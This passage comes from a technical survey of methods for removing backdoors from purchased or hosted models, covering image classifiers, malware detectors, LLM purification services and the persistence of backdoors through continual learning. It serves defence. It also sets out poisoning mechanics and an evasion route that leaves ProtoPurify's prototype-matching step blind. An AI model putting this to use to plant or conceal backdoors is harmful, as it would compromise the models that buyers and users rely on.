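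In the 2023 comparison, both plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM ran for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. FT-SAM cut the ASR of Blended to 4.91%, compared with 82.22% for plain fine-tuning. For LF, the figures were 3.81% and 93.89%, and for SSBA they were 2.80% and 90.04%. After FT-SAM, none of the ten backdoors had an ASR above 5%, and the average was 2.47%.

FT-SAM's advantage was even clearer with 1% of the training data, or 500 images. Plain fine-tuning left the ASR at 87.98% for Blended and 98.87% for LF, while no backdoor exceeded 4.64% after FT-SAM. Clean accuracy fell by one to three points in most of these models. On Tiny ImageNet, with 5% clean data, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR from 89.64% to 1.16% but lowered accuracy from 56.35% to 52.18%. Plain fine-tuning kept accuracy at 55.75% but left the average ASR at 41.76%.

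A value of $\rho$ that is too small can leave a backdoor in place, and the defender would not notice. The researchers used $\rho = 8$ for Tiny ImageNet and for German traffic signs. They found that a wide range of values worked, but they could check this with the real triggers, which a defender would not have. Their main tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, and plain fine-tuning is known to do worse at rates of 1% or less. Testing FT-SAM at those rates would be valuable.

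Combining two defences can work less well than using the better one alone. When the neurons that fine-pruning removes were pruned before FT-SAM, the attack success rate was 17.42% for LF and 33.76% for the label-consistent backdoor, compared with 3.81% and 3.52% for FT-SAM alone.

### Forgetting and relearning

Liu and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a defender could add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise the network would forget the backdoor, although in the extreme case this amounts to training from scratch. SEAM, the method of *Selective Amnesia*, uses wrong labels instead of noise:

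1. Set aside a small random part of the clean set and give each example a random wrong label. Draw new wrong labels in every epoch.
2. Train the model on these examples until its accuracy on their true labels falls below a threshold, which is 20% for ten classes. This usually takes fewer than ten epochs.
3. Train the model on the rest of the clean set with the correct labels until it reaches 97% of its original accuracy.

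Zhu and colleagues use a linear approximation of the network to argue that forgetting grows with the gap between the labels and the model's current predictions, and that random wrong labels make this gap as large as possible for a given set of images. They tested this by training a CIFAR-10 model for one epoch on 1,000 clean images, varying the number of wrong labels from 100 to 1,000. As that number rose, clean accuracy and attack success both fell to almost zero, with attack success falling slightly faster.

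The researchers argue that relearning restores the ordinary task without the backdoor because the network treats clean test inputs much like the clean training examples and treats triggered inputs differently. If that is right, SEAM should work less well against backdoors whose triggered inputs have nearly the same features as clean ones. Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend to have this property, and in the researchers' tests its ASR after SEAM was about 22%, compared with 7% to 9% for the label-consistent attack.

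SEAM did much better on the attacks in its main tests. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with 50 images for forgetting and 5,000 for relearning, it cut a reflection backdoor's success rate from 100% to 2.10% and lowered accuracy from 93.09% to 92.07%. On clean CIFAR-10 models, it lowered accuracy by about one point on average.

The researchers also tested SEAM on models from TrojAI, a US government competition in detecting backdoors. Each model came with a clean set about 0.1% the size of its training data, or a handful of examples per class. SEAM reached an average fidelity of 88% to 93% across five rounds of the competition, compared with 63% to 73% for fine-pruning. It took less than a minute per model, while fine-pruning took more than half an hour. In three of the rounds, the models classified the sentiment of a text or labelled the names in it. The fidelity figures don't separate lost accuracy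 from surviving backdoors.

For SEAM to work, the clean set has to be free of triggers. Adding one triggered example to the 5,000 used for relearning reduced average fidelity from 98.2% to 95.2%, and adding 50 reduced it to 65%. Forgetting mainly changes the layers near the output and leaves the early layers largely unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that SEAM suppresses a backdoor without removing every trace of it.

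ULRL (short for "unlearn and relearn"), from Min, Pham and Sun, uses forgetting only to find out which part of the classifier head to reset:

1. Save the model. Then train it on the clean set to increase the loss, until its accuracy on that set falls below 20%.
2. For each class, measure how much the head's weights have changed. Flag the classes with unusually large changes.
3. Restore the saved model and give the flagged classes new random weights in the head.
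4. Train the whole network for 20 epochs on the clean set, with a penalty that keeps the flagged weights from returning to their old direction.

With $S$ for the flagged classes, $w_i$ for the current weights of class $i$ in the head and $w_i^{\text{ori}}$ for the original ones, the last step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i\cdot w_i^{\text{ori}}}{\lVert w_i\rVert_2\,\lVert w_i^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2}.$$

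The penalty resembles the one in feature shift tuning, but it applies only to the flagged classes. This preserves what the rest of the head has learned, which matters when the clean set has only a few images per class. In the researchers' example of a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor, ULRL flagged two of the ten classes, including the attacker's target. It reset only 1,026 parameters, and the attack success rate fell from 99.92% to 0.49% within eight epochs.

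With 1% clean data, ULRL reduced the average attack success rate of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.18% to 1.23%. Fine-pruning reduced it to 25.41% and feature shift tuning to 11.44%. The difference in accuracy was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where ULRL lowered accuracy by one to five points in most models and feature shift tuning lowered it by about 30.

Some of the ASRs look too low. On Tiny ImageNet with the ResNet variant, the ASR was 0.00% for every attack, whereas a clean model with 55% accuracy and errors spread evenly across classes would have an ASR of about 0.2%. As with feature shift tuning, the tuned model may have learned to avoid the target class rather than to ignore the trigger.

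ULRL did worse on VGG19, where it left an average ASR of 12.66% on CIFAR-10, with SSBA at 36.93% and WaNet at 25.72%. It was also unreliable against several attacks when it had only 50 or 100 clean images. Min, Pham and Sun chose different learning rates and penalties for different networks and datasets, and they report that higher learning rates removed some of the backdoors that had survived. A defender who can't measure the ASR wouldn't know that the learning rate was too low.

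### Reconstructing the trigger

Fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels removes most backdoors, but the defender doesn't have the trigger. Neural Cleanse, introduced earlier as a detection method, can supply a substitute:

1. Run the detection search and flag any class that needs only an abnormally small patch.
2. Add that patch to some of the clean images, keep their correct labels, and fine-tune the model on them together with the unaltered images.

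This can work very well when the reconstructed patch resembles the trigger. When Neural Cleanse flags no class, there is nothing to train against. This is presumably why the LF, SIG, SSBA and WaNet models in the 2023 comparison had the same ASR and almost the same accuracy before and after the treatment. Neural Cleanse cut the ASR of BadNets to 0.90%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 57.22%. It is also slow for models with many classes because it runs one search per class.

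I-BAU, short for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, needs neither a target class nor a small patch. It looks for one pattern $\delta$ that disrupts the model's answers on all clean images, and trains the model to resist it:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big].$$

1. Keep the weights $\theta$ fixed and search for the pattern $\delta$, within the size limit $C$, that raises the average loss most.
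2. Add $\delta$ to the clean images, keep the correct labels, and update the weights to lower the loss.
3. Repeat both steps, because the most damaging pattern changes with the weights.

The word "implicit" refers to how I-BAU handles this dependence. If $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the worst pattern for the weights $\theta$, the full gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L + \left(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L.$$

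Simpler adversarial training treats the pattern as fixed and drops the right-hand term. I-BAU approximates that term without following every step of the search for $\delta$.

I-BAU reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 5.73% in the 2023 comparison, the best result after FT-SAM. On Tiny ImageNet the average was 60.54%, and BadNets still succeeded 95.92% of the time, although plain fine-tuning removed it almost completely. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger images make the search harder. I-BAU also needs more data than some other methods. When Min, Pham and Sun tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1% clean data, the average ASR was 50.33% and accuracy fell by more than ten points.

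*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Zhu et al., 2026) retested both methods against its own method, BI-BAU, using a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 5% clean data. Across eight attacks, the average ASR was 28.06% after Neural Cleanse and 33.77% after I-BAU. Both methods failed against SIG and the newer Narcissus, two attacks that keep the poisoned images' labels correct. SIG's ASR was 99.57% after Neural Cleanse and 93.62% after I-BAU, and Narcissus's was 80.88% and 99.68%.

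The researchers attribute these failures to the difficulty of separating clean and backdoor features. This explanation fits SIG poorly, because Zhang and colleagues measured an angle of 72° between its gradients and those of clean inputs, which they count as close to orthogonal. It also doesn't explain why I-BAU reduced SIG to 1.32% in the 2023 comparison. The results for Neural Cleanse against Blended differ just as much, at 84.31% in 2023 and 0.00% in 2026. These methods evidently depend heavily on how the backdoored model was trained, which a buyer rarely knows.

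Newer methods based on the same ideas did better in the 2026 test but were still weak against SIG. BTI-DBF, which also reconstructs triggers, left an attack success rate of 16.83% on average and 83.26% for SIG. SAU, which also trains against disruptive patterns, left 9.96% on average and 35.22% for SIG, and it lowered clean accuracy by about six points.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with variants of ResNet-18. Each result column gives the average ASR after the defence, then the change in clean accuracy in points. The 5% column comes from Zhu and colleagues (2023) and the 1% column from Min, Pham and Sun. Both used a poisoning rate of 10% for nearly all attacks, but their attacks and training settings differed, so methods are best compared within one column.

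The accuracy changes exclude models that started below 85% accuracy. The attack had made those models worse at their ordinary task, and almost any further training improved them. Including them would change FT-SAM's average from a 0.5-point loss to a 0.9-point gain.

| Method | Clean data needed | Result with 5% | Result with 1% | Cost | Weak cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5% or more | 38.81%, −0.7 | not tested | One training run | Blended, LF, SSBA |
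| Fine-pruning | 5% or more | 21.72%, −0.4 | 25.41%, −0.8 | 798 s | Label-consistent, TrojanNN |
| NAD | About 10% | 23.69%, −1.1 | not tested | Two training runs | Blended, LF, SSBA |
| FT-SAM | 1% | 2.47%, −0.5 | not tested | Two gradients per batch | Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet |
| SEAM | 0.1% to 10% | not tested | not tested | 686 s | Adaptive-Blend |
| ULRL | 1% | not tested | 1.23%, −1.0 | 80 s | VGG19 |
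| Neural Cleanse | 5% | 63.38%, −5.0 | not tested | 1,662 s | LF, SIG, SSBA, WaNet |
| I-BAU | 5% | 5.73%, −4.1 | 50.33%, −13.1 | 39 s | Tiny ImageNet, SIG, Narcissus |

The data requirements are rough estimates from the tests described above. The times for fine-pruning, ULRL and I-BAU come from tests on one machine with 1% clean data. The times for SEAM and Neural Cleanse come from *Selective Amnesia*, which used 10% clean data for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Fine-pruning took 1,293 seconds in the *Selective Amnesia* test, so the two groups of times are not directly comparable.

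FT-SAM, SEAM and ULRL have the best results, but these were reported by the researchers who developed them, and the 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues did not include any of the three. That omission matters because I-BAU also looked strong in 2023 but did much worse in later tests with other models. The evidence for FT-SAM is somewhat stronger than for the other two because it was compared with more methods under the same conditions and its results held across clean sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. However, this evidence does not show that FT-SAM would work against the attacks that defeated I-BAU in 2026.

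### Choosing a method

**If the clean set has at least 1% of the training data,** FT-SAM is the best method to try next for an image classifier. The defender only has to change the update step, not the network or the training data. As with plain fine-tuning, it is safer to fix in advance the settings, including $\rho$ and the number of epochs.

SEAM is more suitable if the clean set has only a few examples per class. It also reached higher fidelity than fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse on TrojAI's text models. Feature shift tuning is another option for image datasets with few classes.

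**If computing power is limited,** the defender can use ULRL or I-BAU, which are both quick on small networks, but I-BAU needs more clean data. ULRL is the better choice for a ResNet with 1% clean data, and the classes it flags may help later checks. Neural Cleanse is hard to justify for a model with hundreds of classes, unless the defender has reason to suspect that the trigger is a small fixed patch and wants to reconstruct it.

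**The choice of method also depends on the type of model.** Most of the evidence comes from convolutional image networks, and ULRL was clearly weaker on VGG19 than on the ResNet variant. Feature shift tuning did well in at least one test on large image transformers. SEAM can fail when the attacker controls the architecture and builds the backdoor as a separate network inside the model. The defender should compare the delivered architecture with the one they ordered before tuning.

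A defender who wants to try a second method should start from a copy of the original suspect model. Running the second method on a model changed by the first makes a loss of accuracy harder to trace to one method, and the published results for each method do not apply to the combination.

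## Models bought or hosted as a service

FT-SAM, ULRL and most of the other methods compared so far need someone who can read and change every weight of the model. A customer who receives the model as a file can do this. A customer who rents access may only be able to upload training examples, or send inputs and get predictions back, in which case the provider has to do some or all of the backdoor removal.

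### Four levels of access

| What the customer can change | Possible removal steps | Who carries them out | What the customer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | Any method that needs only the weights and a clean set | Customer | The source of the clean set |
| Only the last layers or an adapter | Training a new head or adapter | Customer | All the frozen layers |
| Only the examples sent to a fine-tuning interface | Plain fine-tuning, perhaps SEAM | Provider, with the customer's data | Which weights the provider trains, and how |
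| Nothing (predictions only) | None | Provider | The whole model |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the user trains on top of a frozen model. It can cancel the effect of a backdoor in the frozen weights, but the backdoor remains there, and its effect may return when someone removes or replaces the adapter. Training only a new head is an even weaker defense. It left the BadEncoder backdoor intact and failed against backdoors planted at low poisoning rates.

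With a fine-tuning interface, the customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer can query the new model but not inspect it. The customer can't prune neurons, reset the head or replace the optimiser, which rules out fine-pruning, feature shift tuning, FT-SAM and ULRL. SEAM might still be possible because it works by changing the training labels. The customer could run one job with random wrong labels, query the model to see whether accuracy has fallen far enough, and then run a second job with correct labels.

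Both approaches depend on details that only the provider knows. The customer should ask which weights a fine-tuning job trains, what learning rate it uses and which checkpoint it returns, because each affects whether a backdoor survives.

A customer who gets only predictions cannot remove a backdoor from the model. The main option is to filter the inputs, by disrupting possible triggers or rejecting suspicious inputs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, warn that such filters can require up to a hundred times as much processing and often balance security and accuracy poorly. The provider can also replace the model at any time, so the customer's earlier test results may no longer apply.

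### Purifying a purchased malware detector

A malware detector is a good example of a model that a customer buys outright. The vendor supplies a network that labels files as benign or malicious, and the attacker wants it to label malicious files as benign when they contain the trigger. Most earlier defences for malware detectors search the training set for poisoned files or change how the detector is trained. A buyer who receives only the finished weights can do neither. Even a buyer who obtained the training files and found the poisoned ones would have to train a new detector without them.

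PBP, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, needs only the weights and a small clean set with both benign and malicious files. It starts from the observation that a trigger shifts the activations of the neurons that carry the backdoor, and that this shift grows from layer to layer. The first phase tries to find these neurons:

1. Create a new network with the same architecture and random weights.
2. Train it on the clean set to classify files correctly and, at the same time, to match the suspect model's activations in each layer.
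3. In each layer, mark the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients.

The loss for step 2 is

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\sum_{l}\Big(\lVert \mu_l - \tilde\mu_l\rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma^2_l - \tilde\sigma^2_l\rVert_2\Big),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mu_l$ and $\sigma^2_l$ are the means and variances of the suspect model's activations in layer $l$, and the symbols with a tilde are those of the new network. The layers in question use batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and variance. The penalty compares the two networks neuron by neuron, so a mark found in the new network can be applied to the same position in the suspect model. Nguyen and colleagues expect the new network to rebuild the backdoor as it learns to match the old one, and treat the neurons with the largest gradients as the likely carriers.

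It is unclear how much the new network can learn about the backdoor this way. The paper describes the target as the means and variances that the suspect model recorded during its original training, which included poisoned files, but the formula compares the two networks on the same batch of clean files, none of which contains the trigger.

The second phase changes the suspect model itself:

1. Add random noise to all its weights.
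2. Fine-tune it on the clean set, alternating ordinary steps with steps that reverse the gradient for the marked neurons.

A reversed step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m\odot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}-1 & \text{for marked neurons}\\ \;\;\,1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The noise makes the model worse on clean files, so fine-tuning has errors to correct. With noise alone, the model often returns to its backdoored state, much as the toy model did after a reset. The reversed steps push the marked neurons away from that state, and the ordinary steps limit the damage to accuracy.

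Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the procedure converges if the learning rate is small enough. But the proof is for a version that reverses the gradient for every weight in every second step, whereas PBP reverses it only for the marked neurons. The proof also doesn't show whether the resulting model still has a backdoor.

### Results for Windows and Android malware

The researchers tested PBP on two datasets. EMBER has 2,351 features for each of 1.1 million Windows files. The AndroZoo sample contains 149,534 Android apps, about 90% of them benign. Both attacks leave the poisoned files correctly labeled, because antivirus companies usually assign the labels and the attacker can't change them.

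The EMBER attack, Explanation-guided, picks feature values that a detector associates with harmless files and uses them as a trigger for any malware. The trigger in the AndroZoo attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, works for only one malware family. The table gives results with a clean set 10% the size of the training data. Each range covers poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning | ASR after PBP | Clean accuracy after PBP |
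|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 98.79–99.43% | 99.50–99.87% | 15.44–17.83% | 96.41–96.57% |
| AndroZoo | 82.91–99.90% | 81.53–100% | 0.89–13.26% | 96.64–96.88% |

Plain fine-tuning failed on both datasets. On EMBER, linear probing, FT-init, FE-tuning and feature shift tuning also left the attack success rate above 99%. On AndroZoo, FE-tuning and feature shift tuning removed the backdoor almost completely at a poisoning rate of 2%, but at 0.5% the attack still succeeded 70% of the time after FE-tuning and 81% after feature shift tuning. This matches the earlier finding from images that backdoors planted at low poisoning rates are harder to remove.

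The EMBER figures need a different baseline from most others because a detector without any backdoor already classified 70.19% of the triggered files as benign. The trigger consists of features that any detector trained on this data would associate with benign files. Removing the backdoor completely would therefore lower the rate only to about 70%. PBP lowered it much further by making the detector more likely to flag files as malicious in general, which also explains part of the detector's loss of accuracy. On AndroZoo, the clean detector's rate was 0.01%, so the attack's remaining success there comes from the backdoor.

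### How much clean data PBP needs

Nguyen and colleagues state in their abstract that PBP needs only 1% of the training data to reduce attack success from 100% to almost zero. The result comes from the AndroZoo dataset, where 1% is 983 apps. The table covers the same four poisoning rates as before.

| Clean set | ASR after PBP | Clean accuracy after PBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.73–4.00% | 91.29–95.74% |
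| 2% | 0.21–18.40% | 93.55–96.51% |
| 5% | 8.21–14.88% | 96.29–96.51% |
| 10% | 0.89–13.26% | 96.64–96.88% |

The smallest clean set gave some of the lowest attack success rates but also the largest loss of accuracy. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, accuracy fell from 98.53% to 91.29%, while a detector that called every app benign would score about 90%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute PBP's loss of accuracy to benign files that the detector now labels as malware. If false alarms account for the whole drop, the purified detector wrongly flags an additional

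$$\frac{98.53 - 91.29}{0.90} \approx 8\%$$

of harmless apps. A detector that flags more files of every kind also catches more triggered malware, so the low attack success rate with 1% of the data is less impressive than it looks.

Ordinary fine-tuning after PBP can recover some of the lost accuracy. After PBP with 10% clean data, 20 more epochs raised accuracy on AndroZoo by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Attack success rose from 3.83% to 5.73% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but fell at the three higher rates. The extra epochs are worth trying when false alarms cause serious problems.

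The mix of files in the clean set matters as much as its size. When the clean set had malware from only three families, the AndroZoo backdoor still worked 100% of the time after PBP. With malware from about 30 of the training data's 323 families, it worked 0.62% of the time. Attack success also fell from 49.15% to 0.14% when the clean set had four malicious apps for every 100 benign ones instead of one. A buyer is therefore better off collecting malware from many families, even if that means only one or two samples of the rarer ones.

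The amount of noise is harder to choose. More noise lowered both attack success and accuracy, and the recommended standard deviation is between 0.5 and 1.0. As with $\rho$ in FT-SAM, a buyer can't tell when the noise is too low to remove the backdoor. A buyer also can't tell when too few neurons are marked, and the backdoor survived when PBP marked only 0.1% of them.

PBP also works on images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it was about as good as feature shift tuning. On VGG19, where feature shift tuning left the Blended backdoor working 24% to 29% of the time, PBP reduced that rate to between 5% and 10%. PBP is therefore a reasonable candidate for networks like VGG19, although accuracy fell by three to five points.

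### When the user can train only a few layers

Some users have the full weights but not enough memory to train them all. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, such a user downloads an encoder, collects a labelled dataset, and trains a three-layer head. The encoder, the dataset or both may carry a backdoor, and the user has no separate clean set. A dishonest provider who supplies both can plant the same trigger in each, so cleaning only one may not remove the backdoor. Getting the encoder and the data from unrelated sources makes this attack much harder.

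Defences designed for fully trained networks do badly when only a head is trained on a frozen encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 head on a clean encoder, with 20% of the target class poisoned, and tried six methods for detecting the poisoned examples. The most successful method against BadNets found 72% of the poisoned images, but a head trained on the remaining data still had an attack success rate of 76%. Poisoned images no longer form a separate group in feature space in this setting, so detectors that rely on that separation miss many of them.

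Another method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, assumes that a network learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and makes it unlearn the examples it fits first. In a test on German traffic signs, the method selected 392 images, none of them poisoned. Clean accuracy fell from 77.51% to 46.70%, and the BadNets backdoor still worked 64.92% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called T-Core, which searches for clean examples instead of poisoned ones:

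1. Train the head on the whole dataset. In each class, find the examples that belong to the largest cluster in every layer examined. Of these, select the ones whose nearest neighbours change least between layers, up to 1% of the class.
2. Give the selected examples random wrong labels, and train the head on them together with the rest of the data. Add the examples with the highest loss to the clean set. Repeat until the clean set contains 10% of the data.
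3. Change only the encoder's normalisation layers, so that the classifier does badly on the dataset. Then learn which of the encoder's channels (its separate feature detectors) help most to restore accuracy on the clean set.
4. Give the least helpful 10% of the channels new random weights, and train them and a new head on the clean set. Gradually add more examples that appear clean, until the set contains 90% of the data.

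The wrong labels in step 2 make the head worse at classifying clean images, but they don't affect the rule that links the trigger to the target class. The examples with the highest loss are therefore very likely to be clean. With a frozen encoder, many clean images also have a low loss, so an earlier method that treats the lowest-loss examples as poisoned fails.

The selection in step 1 included no poisoned examples in 212 of 225 tests across five datasets. Most of the errors occurred on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that often show extra digits. The method assumes that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones in every class, and in these tests at most 30% of the target class was poisoned. A provider who controls the dataset could poison a larger share, so the user should inspect any class that looks unusual.

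T-Core trains fewer weights but still has to change parts of the encoder. It suits a user who has the full weights but limited computing power. Customers whose contract or interface lets them train only a new head can't use it and have to ask the provider to purify the encoder.

### Purification as a service

A customer who has the weights but not the skill or computing power to purify them could send the model to a specialist. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose such a service for large language models. Their method, ProtoPurify, assumes that a dishonest provider has fine-tuned a known, clean base model and planted a backdoor in the process. The service doesn't need the trigger, the attacker's output or the customer's data.

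ProtoPurify relies on the finding that different backdoors often change a model's weights in similar directions. The service collects examples of these directions in advance. It fine-tunes the base model twice on the same public dataset, once with a backdoor and once without, and subtracts the clean weights from the backdoored ones:

$$v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}.$$

The subtraction leaves mostly the changes that the backdoor caused. The service repeats this for many attacks and datasets, usually with 50 differences per dataset, and averages the differences for each dataset into a prototype. When a customer submits a model, the service does the following:

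1. Subtract the base model's weights from the customer's, and choose the prototype most similar to the result.
2. Compare the two layer by layer, and find the layer where the similarity rises sharply. Leave the layers below it unchanged, because they mainly handle basic features of language.
3. In each remaining layer, split every matrix of weight changes into simple components by singular value decomposition: $\Delta W = \sum_i \lambda_i a_i b_i^{\top}$.
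4. Measure how strongly each component overlaps with the matching part $\Delta P$ of the prototype: $c_i = |\langle \Delta P, a_i b_i^{\top}\rangle|$.
5. Shrink the components with unusually large overlaps by 90% to 100%, and add the changes back to the base model.

None of these steps involves training, so purifying a model takes only 5 to 10 minutes. Building the collection takes more resources, and the service must do it separately for each base model.

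Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPurify on two fairly small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They claim it reduces attack success rates to below 10% while lowering clean performance by less than 3%. All six attack success rates on the text-generation tasks were below 10%, but only 16 of 40 were on the classification tasks, where the highest was 33.1%. Accuracy also sometimes fell by more than they claimed. For example, one Llama model's accuracy on an emotion-classification task fell from 94.9% to 86.1%.

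The collection has to include backdoors similar to the one in the customer's model. After purification with only ten randomly chosen differences, attacks still succeeded 24% to 37% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% when the ten matched the attack's type of trigger. In the main tests, the researchers left out differences based on the dataset under test, but apparently not those based on the same attack, so the classification results may be too optimistic for a customer whose model contains a new kind of backdoor.

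An attacker might also design a backdoor to survive the service. Chen and colleagues tested attackers who strengthened the backdoor's components in advance, and ProtoPurify still reduced average attack success to between 8% and 11%, even when the attacker knew the prototype. They did not test a more obvious strategy, which is to plant the backdoor at right angles to the prototype. $c_i$ would then be close to zero for the components that carry the backdoor, so ProtoPurify would leave them unchanged.

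The customer also has to trust the base model. ProtoPurify edits only the difference between the submitted model and the base, so any backdoor already in the base survives. The customer should find out exactly which base model the vendor used and get a copy from its original publisher.

Sending the weights away creates further risks. The weights may contain trade secrets, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and a dishonest service could plant a backdoor in the model it returns. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a security company could instead run its defence on the customer's machines. This keeps the weights private, and the customer can keep a copy of the original model to compare with the purified one.

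## Models that keep being updated

Owners usually keep updating a model after they buy or purify it. For example, the maker of a malware detector trains it on new samples, and the user of a language model fine-tunes it for another task. If the new data are clean, this further training might unintentionally weaken a backdoor. But owners want the model to keep what it has learned, and the methods that prevent forgetting can also preserve a backdoor.

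### What routine updates do to a backdoor

In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) updated image classifiers 15 times. They first trained each model on half of the training images from MNIST (digits) or CIFAR-10 (photographs). To imitate a changing environment, they altered the remaining images a little more at each update, rotating the digits by another 4° or shifting the colours of the photographs further. Without updates, accuracy fell from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 kept accuracy steady and, once the poisoning had stopped, gradually lowered the success rates of BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors.

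Backdoors faded faster when the data changed more between updates. This fits the earlier explanation based on small gradients.

The researchers measured a backdoor's survival as the number of updates through which its attack success rate stayed above 50%. Backdoors from the initial training usually outlasted those introduced in an update, and conspicuous triggers outlasted faint ones. As the poisoning rate rose, survival first increased and then fell to zero. An attacker who also poisoned later updates kept the backdoor working longer.

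Li and colleagues also prove that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor, but only for strongly convex losses. Such a loss has a single minimum, so training on clean data must end at the clean model. The toy model with a shared weight had infinitely many minima, some with a working backdoor. A deep network can also have many minima, so the proof doesn't guarantee that updates will remove a backdoor from a real model.

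A higher learning rate made backdoors fade faster but damaged the model. At a constant rate of 0.5, no backdoor survived one update, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 60% after 15 updates. A slanted triangular schedule raises the rate from zero to a peak of up to 0.5 and then lowers it to zero. With this schedule, backdoors failed to survive one update in most cases, and accuracy was 91% after 15 updates. The schedule resembles one cycle of super-fine-tuning, and an owner can use it for an update that is needed anyway. However, a backdoor that still works on 40% of triggered inputs is not counted as having survived.

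### How continual learning protects old knowledge

The classes stayed the same throughout those tests, but forgetting is much worse when each update adds new ones. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a network attack detector on eight kinds of traffic, two at a time. After four rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy over all eight was 0.52%. Most continual learning methods try to prevent this through regularisation or replay.

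Regularisation methods restrict how the model can change while it learns a new task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of a weight before the update, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old task depends on that weight. EWC computes $F_i$ from squared gradients on the old task's data. The penalty holds important weights near their old values and lets the rest move freely. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses a similar penalty but estimates importance during training, from how much each weight's movement lowered the loss. Learning without forgetting (LwF) restricts outputs instead of weights. It records the old model's predictions on the new data and trains the updated model to reproduce them while it learns the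 new labels.

Replay methods let the weights move but keep training or checking the model on old material. A-GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, stores a small number of old examples. Let $g$ be the gradient on new data and $m$ the gradient on a batch from the store. If $g\cdot m$ is negative, a step that helps the new task would harm the old one, so A-GEM replaces $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g\cdot m}{m\cdot m}\,m.$$

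The corrected gradient is perpendicular to $m$, so a small step along it leaves the average loss on the stored batch almost unchanged. Deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to generate imitations of the old data and mixes these with the new data, so it stores no real examples.

The toy model suggests how EWC could protect a backdoor even if the owner has only clean data. The backdoor in that model failed only if the shared weight $v$ fell from 1 to below 1/3. Clean inputs also depend on $v$, so EWC treats it as important and pulls it back towards 1. With A-GEM, more depends on what is in the store. If it contains triggered examples with the attacker's label, $m$ includes the backdoor's gradient, and the correction can block updates that would have weakened the backdoor. Both arguments follow from the formulas and don't show how large the effect is in a real network.

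### Backdoors in a sequence of clean tasks

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, tested whether standard backdoors last as a model learns new tasks. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained a ResNet-18 on them in turn with Learning without Forgetting (LwF). In the first task they planted a BadNets backdoor, a backdoor whose trigger varied between images, or one whose poisoned images kept their correct labels. All three failed after two or three further tasks. The model at first relied on the trigger and classified a triggered picture of a dog as a cat, but it later relied on the dog's face and classified the picture correctly.

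The backdoors had probably not disappeared, though. In a broader comparison with LwF, the same three attacks had average success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks. An attack that always worked for the first three tasks and never afterwards would average only 60%. Many triggered images must therefore still have produced the attacker's label late in the sequence, even if the example picture no longer did.

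In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues measured how far the weights moved in a small network with three hidden layers as it learned handwritten digits two at a time. The average parameter change between tasks was 3.93 under EWC and 9.52 under A-GEM. The difference is unsurprising, since EWC penalises changes to the weights and A-GEM does not.

This experiment did not measure attack success, so it does not show that backdoors last longer under regularisation than under replay. When the researchers compared standard backdoors under LwF (regularisation) and DGR (replay), attack success declined similarly under both. The total distance also leaves out the direction of movement, which affects whether a backdoor survives.

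A third experiment followed individual neurons in a ResNet-18 that learned the CIFAR-10 tasks with A-GEM. The researchers picked 200 neurons that were important for the first task and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random ones. The standard deviation among the important neurons was 0.22, so the weights of some of them changed considerably.

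A-GEM has no penalty that would keep these weights from changing, but Guo and colleagues found that the tasks relied on largely different neurons, with at most 6.4% overlap between any two tasks. Training on new tasks may therefore leave the old task's neurons unchanged.

If a backdoor depends on weights that the old task needs, anything that preserves performance on that task will probably preserve the backdoor too. This would explain how a backdoor could survive many updates, but it is still an inference for ordinary attacks. The standard backdoors weakened even though the important neurons barely changed, perhaps because these backdoors depended mostly on other weights.

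### Poisoned examples in the replay memory

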